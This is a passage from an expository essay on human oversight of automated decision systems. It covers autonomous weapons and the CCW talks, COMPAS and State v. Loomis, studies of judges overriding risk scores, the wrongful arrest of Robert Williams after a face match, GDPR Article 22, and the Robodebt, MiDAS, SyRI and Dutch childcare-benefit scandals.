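The philosopher Robert Sparrow described the accountability problem, which other writers call the responsibility gap, in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers can say they warned the army about the risk and could not predict what a learning system would do. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it seems to blame him. Punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so using such weapons would be unethical.

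A commander who releases a weapon he knows to be unpredictable can be blamed for recklessness, but this doesn't settle who is responsible when everyone took reasonable care. A government that assigns all the blame to commanders may create another moral crumple zone, in which an officer answers for software he had no means of assessing. Anderson and Waxman (2013) argue in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that individual criminal liability is only one form of accountability, since states and armed forces can also be held responsible for what their weapons do. They warn that insisting on individual liability could block machines that would spare civilians.

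Opponents also doubt that machines could follow the laws of war. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. *Losing Humanity* argues that these judgments require a human understanding of people's intentions and the wider situation. The United States replies that the weapon doesn't have to make them itself. A commander can restrict it to an enemy headquarters, much as gunners aim artillery at an area, or have it look for a signal that civilian objects don't give off.

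That works fairly well for radars but badly for people, because a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer or someone about to surrender, and he emits no signal that shows which. Conditions can also change after launch, which is why the directive sets time limits. The American paper's example is a ceasefire agreed between the authorisation and the attack.

The objection from dignity would apply even if the software made no mistakes. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, argued in 2013 that leaving lethal decisions to machines means no human deliberates about taking a life. His report called for national moratoria. Amoroso and Tamburrini say that one purpose of human control is to ensure that a moral agent makes such decisions. Anderson and Waxman doubt that it matters whether a human or a machine decides, if the machine behaves at least as well. A gunner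 shelling a distant trench knows he is about to kill people and can refuse, even though he does not deliberate about the individuals in it. Human Rights Watch worries about losing that possibility of refusal, since a dictator could use autonomous weapons against his own people without needing soldiers who might disobey.

Supporters of autonomous weapons often begin with missile defence, where a human gunner is too slow. The United States cites Patriot, the Aegis system on warships and Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Campaigners had already exempted such defences from their proposed ban, so the two sides disagree about how far to extend the exemption. In its paper, the United States says it expects autonomous functions to be preferable to manual control in more situations.

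The paper also uses the Patriot record selectively. It concludes that failures often result from operator error and that better training could prevent them. But training would not have fixed the unreliable identification system or the weak links between air defence systems that the Defense Science Board also found.

Precision may be a better argument. Another American paper from 2018, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's primer, says that automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If that is right, a ban could lead to more deaths. But the quoted claim doesn't specify how often this benefit would occur. Human Rights Watch points out that testers would struggle to reproduce a real battlefield with an enemy who keeps changing tactics. Few such weapons were in use, so both sides were largely making predictions.

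The remaining dispute was over whether the world needed new law. Anderson and Waxman argue that autonomy will arrive in small steps, which makes a ban hard to define and harder to enforce. They want governments instead to develop shared standards gradually under the existing laws of war. The United States adds that technical progress could quickly make any new international standard obsolete, and it prefers each state to review its own weapons.

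Reviewers in a national review can see classified designs, but other countries have to take the results on trust. The secrecy around the Pentagon's senior review shows how little those countries might learn. A government can also relax its own policy when a rival moves ahead. A treaty would make that harder, but only for states that joined it.

### The Geneva talks

Campaigners took their case to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol set a promising precedent by banning blinding laser weapons before armies had started using them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, the treaty's 117 member states agreed in November 2013 to hold a meeting of experts the following May. After three years of informal meetings, a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017.

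Delegates never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and they argued at length about what human control meant. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes three forms of control that emerged from the talks. An army can limit the weapon itself, limit where it operates, or let people intervene while it operates. With the drone, this could mean programming it to attack only one kind of radar, sending it only to an isolated airfield, or giving an operator a live link and an abort button.

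In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to these weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States should also review the legality of new weapons, guard against hacking and theft by terrorists, and avoid treating the technology as if it were human or hampering peaceful uses of autonomy.

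The Lieber Institute notes that the United States helped draft the principles and has cited them ever since. They are not legally binding, and they ban nothing. Under the principles, the interaction between people and machines can take various forms and should ensure that weapons are used lawfully, but there is no requirement that a person control each attack. Governments that wanted a ban and governments that wanted no new law could both accept them.

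*Autonomous weapons systems*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, records that in 2016 the ICRC was asking states to set limits on autonomy without saying exactly where. In May 2021 the ICRC proposed a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, along with all those designed or used to attack people. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, and the treaty would limit how long, how widely and on what scale they operate. It would also keep them away from places where civilians are present, and require that people can supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off.

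The drone could be legal under these rules if the army used it over an isolated airfield with a working link to an operator, but not over a coast full of fishing boats. The gun that fires at people would be illegal anywhere, whereas three senior officials could approve it under Directive 3000.09. This is probably the most important practical difference between these rules and the directive. Their limits on time and area are fairly similar, especially after the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023.

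The CCW works by consensus, so any member state could block the proposal. Countries that wanted a treaty had to persuade all the others, including those content with the existing law, before they could even begin negotiating one. The rule also affected the wording of texts that did pass, because delegates had an incentive to remove anything a determined opponent would not accept.

The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was the group's best chance to start negotiations. It ended without progress after Japan, the United States and other countries blocked moves towards legally binding rules, The Japan Times reported. Russia and India had also opposed a treaty. The conference allowed the experts to keep talking, as they have done since, but gave them no mandate to negotiate a treaty. A 2021 US proposal for a voluntary code of conduct also won little support, according to Human Rights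 Watch, which counted more than 70 countries in favour of a new treaty by early 2023.

The consensus rule does give the countries most able to build autonomous weapons a reason to take part, and a treaty would achieve less without them. Supporters of earlier bans also had to choose whether to keep working by consensus. Frustrated with the CCW, they negotiated treaties outside it on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties are much stricter than anything the CCW had agreed on either weapon, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined them.

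## 2013 to 2026: risk scores and face matches in criminal justice

A judge deciding on bail or a sentence has much more time than a Patriot crew, and faces no technical obstacle to ignoring the software. American courts that have allowed risk scores have relied mainly on the judge's discretion to prevent harm from wrong scores. Police forces that use face recognition have similarly promised that an officer will check a match before anyone acts on it.

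### How a risk score is made

A developer uses records of past defendants to find which facts were more common among those who reoffended, and gives each fact a number of points. Staff add up the points for a new defendant and convert the total to a score on a short scale.

The point values in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) are public. On its scale for new arrests, a defendant gets three points for having another charge pending, two for being under 23 and one for missing a single hearing in the past two years. A 21-year-old with a pending charge and one such missed hearing has six of a possible 13 points, which becomes a score of 4 out of 6. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues note in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) that the formula uses neither race nor gender. A second formula, the Decision-Making Framework, combines the scores with local policy and resources to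 recommend, for example, cash bail or release on a signature. The recommendation therefore depends partly on how much risk a county will tolerate.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from the company Northpointe. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, COMPAS scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The judge sees a chart with three bars, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each running from one to ten. Each score ranks the defendant against a comparison group, so an 8 doesn't mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending. Northpointe treats the weights behind the scores as a trade secret.

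Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high violence score even with no violent offences. It expects its staff to disagree with the scoring tool in about 10 percent of cases.

### State v. Loomis

The leading American decision on these scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high COMPAS scores on all three measures of risk, along with a statement that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still cited them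 as factors in "determining the appropriate sentence". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores. He imposed six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process in three ways. He couldn't check their accuracy because the method was secret, they described a group instead of him, and they took his gender into account.

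The court rejected all three arguments. It said Loomis could check the answers that went into the score, such as his 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other evidence showed the score was wrong. It also said judges could use a score when sentencing an individual if they weighed it alongside other facts. The court reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both. It added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

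The justices did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. It may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely live in the community under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must list these limits and warn the judge that:

- the company keeps its method secret;
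- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular checks as populations change;
- Northpointe designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

Judges who read these warnings learn that they should be careful, but not how far to discount a score of 9. The permitted and forbidden uses are also hard to separate, because a judge who decides, based partly on a score, that someone can't be supervised safely in the community will usually send that person to prison.

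In Loomis's case, the sentencing judge had seen the limits on use but not the court's new warnings. The justices upheld the sentence partly because the judge later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if it had never mentioned the tool. The judge may have been right, but judges may not know how much a score influenced them, and an appeal court cannot measure that influence.

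Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She said her colleagues had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers, but had refused a brief from Northpointe.

### Two measures of racial fairness

Two months before the decision, the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), which compared COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with what defendants did over the next two years. Predictions that someone would reoffend were correct for 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants, but the tool more often overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend,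 it had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe replied that the tool was fair because a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. ProPublica answered that this reflected the perspective of the judges who used the tool, which was very different from that of defendants wrongly labelled as future criminals.

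Both sides had described the data correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two kinds of fairness generally conflict when one group reoffends more often than the other. The proof uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of people who reoffend;
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend;
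- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk;
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but are labelled high risk.

They are related by the following identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

A hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 people shows where it comes from. The groups have reoffending rates of 50 and 40 percent. In both, the tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.35, so it labels 65 percent of reoffenders high risk.

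| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffend and labelled high risk (65% of the row above) | 325 | 260 |
| Everyone labelled high risk (the row above divided by 0.6) | 542 | 433 |
| Labelled high risk but don't reoffend | 217 | 173 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person in group A who would not have reoffended is about one and a half times as likely to be labelled high risk as such a person in group B. The developer could bring the error rates closer together by using a different cut-off for each group, but the same label would then mean different things in each. Better predictions would shrink the gap, because a PPV close to 1 leaves few false positives in either group.

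In the Broward data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. These figures are probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent, with little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The records also show only who came to the attention of the police, so if police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the gap in base rates reflects policing.

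The identity applies to any yes-or-no judgment, including a judge's. A judge whose predictions were equally reliable for both races would face the same trade-off, so giving a person the final decision doesn't remove it. Chouldechova says that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and a court can't use the mathematics to decide which kind of error to equalise.

### What judges did with the scores

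Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* noted how little anyone knew about such tools' effects on jailing, crime or racial disparities, and compared Kentucky's bail decisions before and after the change. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. An opinion article in The Hill adds that the number of people in jail fell only slightly, and that this effect also faded. Many of those excused from bail would probably have paid it and gone home anyway.

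Kentucky judges already saw risk scores before June 2011, when a new law added a recommendation of lenient bail for defendants below a certain score. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this cut-off to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. In marginal cases, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Judges had learned nothing new about these defendants, so Albright suggests that the recommendation changed the consequences judges expected from certain decisions. For example, if the official recommendation was release, a judge may worry less about releasing someone who then commits a crime.

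Albright's result is compatible with Stevenson's. Albright studied defendants near the cut-off between 2011 and 2013, while Stevenson followed bail decisions across the state for several years, long enough to see judges return to their old habits.

A 2019 study found that judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black, according to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*. The article attributes the study to Stevenson, but the finding matches an earlier paper by Albright, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. Judges may have known things about these defendants that the researchers couldn't see. Still, the result seriously weakens the argument that the power to override protects against a biased score, because judges can also use that power in a biased way.

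Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied whether judges make more accurate decisions when they override an algorithm's recommendations. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In the American city they studied, cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges released more people than others, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes by comparing judges. They found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic events.

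A later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that public pressure did not improve judges' decisions. Just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and defendants' rates of misconduct barely changed.

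In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioners who run first hearings received the PSA scores and recommendation in a random half of cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. They granted release on a signature to 45 percent of defendants with a score of 5 for new criminal activity when they had the PSA, compared with 58 percent when they did not.

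These changes had no detectable effect on new criminal activity, missed hearings, days in jail or racial disparities. New criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Griffin and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The PSA may have been poor at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on defendants' behavior. The researchers estimate that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants. If so, even perfect predictions would have prevented few crimes.

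*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis by Imai and colleagues, also found that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions, though there were some signs that it made them more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues then used interim data on 1,891 cases to ask whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. They treated cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have caused no trouble after release on a signature.

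Randomisation lets researchers measure a change in these mistakes without knowing how many there were. Suppose each half of the trial contains the same unknown number of harmless defendants. If commissioners with the PSA release 20 more of them than commissioners without it, they must have imposed bail unnecessarily on 20 fewer people. In the real trial, the PSA made no significant difference to any kind of error.

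The recommendations alone would probably have done worse than the human decisions. They called for cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the human decision-maker imposed it in about 25 percent, so following them automatically would have meant more unnecessary bail. The comparison depends on how bad each mistake is. For violent crime, the human decisions appear better if one unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as one wrongful release. Below that ratio, the result is inconclusive. The recommendations of Llama 3, a general-purpose language model given the same facts, were also harsher than the human decisions.

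Angelova and colleagues found that most judges made things worse by overriding an algorithm, but in the Dane County data a human appears to have done better than the PSA. Part of the difference probably comes from the algorithm, since Dane County's recommendations included a strict policy on when to demand bail. The interim Dane County data also appear to come from a single decision-maker, who may have resembled the better 10 percent of judges in Angelova's study.

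Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews this literature and concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This makes it less likely that judges blindly obey scores, but it also weakens the case for buying the tools. In most of these studies, the person could override the score and often did, but this did not make the decisions better.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

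Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a set of numbers, then ranks the photographs in a database by how similar they are to that face. A search for a list of candidates can return plausible faces even if the person in the picture isn't in the database.

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a poor-quality image from the shop's video through face recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams among the possible matches. They stated in their report that the match was only an investigative lead and not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

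A Detroit detective put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. The contractor had not been in the shop during the theft and knew the thief only from the same video. The detective used this identification to get an arrest warrant. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams, who is Black, outside his home in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Before the arrest, nobody had asked him where he was on the day of the theft. During questioning he held the picture of the thief beside his face to show that it wasn't him, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

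Several people had nominally checked the match, including an analyst, the contractor, the detective and the magistrate who signed the warrant, but none of them had evidence independent of the software. It had searched a huge collection of photographs for people who looked like the thief, so it was unsurprising that the contractor also thought Williams looked like him. Someone needed to look for a different kind of evidence, such as fingerprints, phone records or an alibi, because even a more careful comparison of the same two pictures would not have solved this problem.

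Having a real eyewitness confirm a face match doesn't make it reliable either. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The victim had picked her from a line-up that police assembled after a face match. Both the software and the victim were judging resemblance, and a witness choosing among a close lookalike and five random people will tend to pick the lookalike.

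Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed to new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. Detroit police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face match or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They need independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before putting that person in a line-up. The department must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and review every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

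These terms are more useful than the warning on the original report, which told officers what a match was not but left them to decide what else they needed. But the terms apply only to Detroit, and they still depend on officers following them and someone checking that they do.

### American and British rules

In the United States, the rules on risk scores and face matches still come mostly from states, cities and courts. *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. In 2016, the Wisconsin court surveyed other states' laws and found that Kentucky required judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing, while Idaho required some sentencing reports to include reoffending rates for each risk level. A 2019 Idaho law opens the data and methods behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection, so defendants there can examine the tools' weights,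 which Loomis could not do in his case.

*Judging Risk*, a study of risk assessment in Virginia published in the California Law Review, criticises the lack of detailed regulation of what risk assessment tools should contain and how experts should review them. It also found that judges' use of the tools varied widely, even though reformers regarded Virginia's as a national model. A defendant's chance of benefiting from a low score may therefore depend on which judge hears the case.

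By the beginning of 2025, about 15 states had passed some limits on police use of face recognition, and some cities had banned it. Maryland's law, in force since October 2024, restricts searches to certain serious crimes and doesn't allow a match to be the only basis for probable cause. The Detroit settlement is similar, but it also requires independent evidence before a line-up. Without that requirement, police may be able to satisfy the rule by adding a line-up to the match, which is how they came to arrest Williams.

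British police also use live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist and an officer reviews each alert before stopping anyone. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal ruled the force's use unlawful. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras, and the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force had pointed to its officers' review of alerts, but the judges replied that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying faces, so the review did not remove the force's duty to investigate the software.

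Parliament did not pass a dedicated law in response. Police continued to rely on their general powers, within limits set by human rights, equality and data protection law and by official guidance. From December 2025 to February 2026, the Home Office consulted on a legal framework specific to the technology. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, includes a requirement that two people confirm certain biometric identifications.

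Britain has no equivalent of the *Loomis* warnings for risk scores. Probation officers in England and Wales use statistical predictions of reoffending when they advise courts on sentences. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets safeguards for significant decisions that police and other criminal justice bodies make without "meaningful human involvement". A judge who reads a score before passing sentence is meaningfully involved under almost any interpretation, so these safeguards do little to protect a defendant whose score is wrong.

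## 2015 to 2026: wrongful debts, and the right to a human decision

The British phrase "meaningful human involvement" belongs to a much older legal tradition. In 1974 a French newspaper revealed a government plan to link citizens' files through a single identity number, and the protests led to a 1978 law on computers, files and freedoms. The law barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on automated processing that defined his profile or personality. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile as long as it was not their only basis for a decision. A French judge could hardly have weighed a COMPAS score like Loomis's under this law, but an official deciding on a benefit could have used an automated profile along with other evidence.

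The EU's 1995 data protection directive extended the weaker version to all member states. Article 15 covered decisions that significantly affected someone and relied solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness or conduct. While drafting it in 1992, the European Commission had warned that a computer's output can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility, a problem known as automation bias. But the word "solely" excluded such decisions, since a person who defers to a computer is still involved.

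### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR replaced the 1995 rule in May 2018 and, like that rule, covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities issued guidelines to stop companies from avoiding the article by having an employee rubber-stamp the output. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EDPS gives the exams regulator Ofqual's external advisory group as an example of people without such authority. In 2020 Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The group had no power over how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

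The decision must also have "legal" or "similarly significant" effects. Cancelling a benefit has a legal effect because it changes what someone is entitled to. Automatically refusing someone online credit is similarly significant, but choosing which advertisement to show them on a website usually isn't.

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't require human intervention to be one of them. Germany, for example, lets authorities issue fully automated administrative decisions if a law permits it and the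 matter leaves no room for discretion.

Lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, according to Baum and Laux, who regard the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act as a different, corrective kind of involvement. But where an exception applies, the software can decide alone, and a human has to get involved only afterwards, often only if the person affected asks.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

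Australia had no equivalent of Article 22, and its social security law let computers make the decisions officials could make. In 2015 the government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme traces the scheme to a proposal by the Department of Human Services, which pursued debts as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

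People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, because their payment for each fortnight depended on what they had earned in it. The department compared these reports with the yearly pay that employers had reported to the tax office. Officers had made similar comparisons for years, but when the figures differed they often asked the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt the department wrote to recipients instead, asking them to confirm or correct the figures online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't prove when they had earned the money, the system spread their pay evenly over the period and calculated a debt. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, calls this method flawed. Robodebt allowed the department to go from about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

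Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. The full benefit is A$600 a fortnight. She may earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. (These rates are invented and simpler than the real ones.)

| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
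| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on her actual pay | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on her averaged pay | Not applicable | A$150 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$450 |

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing. The system calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, which makes a debt of A$5,850. The department could add a 10 percent recovery fee, bringing the total to A$6,435.

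Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people often claim unemployment benefits because they have lost a job or their work is casual or seasonal, so the method was least reliable for many of the people the department used it on. The woman could disprove the debt with payslips showing when she earned the money, but if the department asked for them six years later, the employer might no longer exist.

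### What the Royal Commission found

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, delivered the Royal Commission's report in July 2023. In a statement the same day, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted her verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024), summarises the report as finding that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act's rules on calculating income. Holmes calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

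The commission found that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. An officer who phoned the woman's employer would have learned within minutes that she had stopped work in the middle of the year. The EDPS recommends that an automated welfare system alert a human operator when income records conflict with what someone has declared. Robodebt treated such a conflict as grounds for a debt, which the recipient then had to disprove.

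Putting an officer back would not have been enough. In the scheme's first stage, in 2015, staff did the averaging themselves. Later versions gave recipients more help from staff but still averaged their pay when better evidence was missing. An officer told to divide A$26,000 by 26 will calculate the same false debt as a computer. Officers had protected people by asking employers for payslips, which provided new evidence, but the department had largely stopped paying for that work.

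LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports that the Department of Social Services repeatedly told the Department of Human Services in January and February 2015 that the plan might need new legislation. The commission found that the proposal that later went to Cabinet was misleading. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, an administrative tribunal repeatedly struck down the use of averaging while the scheme was running. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Appeals by the department would have led to public rulings, but it did not appeal. Each person who won at the tribunal therefore had their own debt cancelled, while the method stayed in place.

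In November 2019 the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the recipients, and stopped relying on averaging alone. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. In 2020 it settled a class action, reduced the averaged debts to zero and apologised. These steps could not undo all the harm, and the commission heard from mothers whose children died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

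The Australian Government promised in its response to put humans "back at the centre" of public services. The commission was more specific about automation. It recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way for people to seek review and plain-language explanations of how the process works. It also wanted agencies to let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms, and proposed a body to audit automated decisions. These measures could have exposed averaging early without requiring an official to approve every debt.

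### Systems that had officials in them

Robodebt used simple arithmetic. Other governments found fraud or overpayments with different kinds of software, and some had officials check the results.

| System | Software | Officials' part |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Fixed rules | Varied, but mostly after someone responded or objected |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Fixed rules | None in about two-thirds of fraud findings |
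| SyRI, Netherlands | Secret risk model; the law allowed machine learning | Investigated people whom the model flagged |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Risk model that learned from past claims, alongside strict legal rules | Reviewed flagged claims and made the decisions |

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. When an employer's records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked. If she didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could find her guilty of fraud. It also spread pay evenly over a quarter, which was much the same mistake as Robodebt's. The penalty for fraud was four times the supposed overpayment, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

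The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. It found that 85 percent of the 40,195 made by the computer alone were wrong, compared with 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff had some part. Staff involvement seems to have helped, but the agency had not assigned cases at random, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of cases staff handled. Nearly half of the findings involving staff were still wrong. Fraud depends on intention, and staff who saw only mismatched records and an unanswered questionnaire had little evidence of what the claimant had intended.

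The Dutch system SyRI ("system risk indication") let public agencies combine records on people's taxes, benefits, debts, work and housing. It flagged people who might be committing fraud, and investigators could then examine them. The government refused to disclose the risk model or the indicators it used. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI for violating the right to private life. The judges could not check how the model worked, and worried that it might be biased, particularly because agencies had used it only in poorer neighbourhoods.

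The court left open whether SyRI's flags were automated decisions under Article 22. Investigators could clear someone the system had wrongly flagged, but this human check came only after agencies had intruded on her privacy and that of all her neighbours by combining and searching their records.

In the childcare benefits scandal, Dutch officials did most of the harm themselves. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no explanation of why the model had selected an application.

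The tax authority also read the law as all or nothing. A parent who had failed to pay a few hundred euros of her share of the costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, perhaps €10,000. Officials applied this rule even when the repayment was plainly disproportionate, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. In other cases, anti-fraud teams treated whole groups of parents as suspects because they used the same childminding agency. The affair affected tens of thousands of parents. A parliamentary inquiry called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month.

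Article 22 would have done little for most of these parents, because officials made the final decisions. They had formal authority to help a family, but their managers, the courts and the prevailing reading of the law discouraged them from using it.

### When producing a score counts as a decision

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with another gap in Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When OQ asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had accepted much the same reasoning in 2014.

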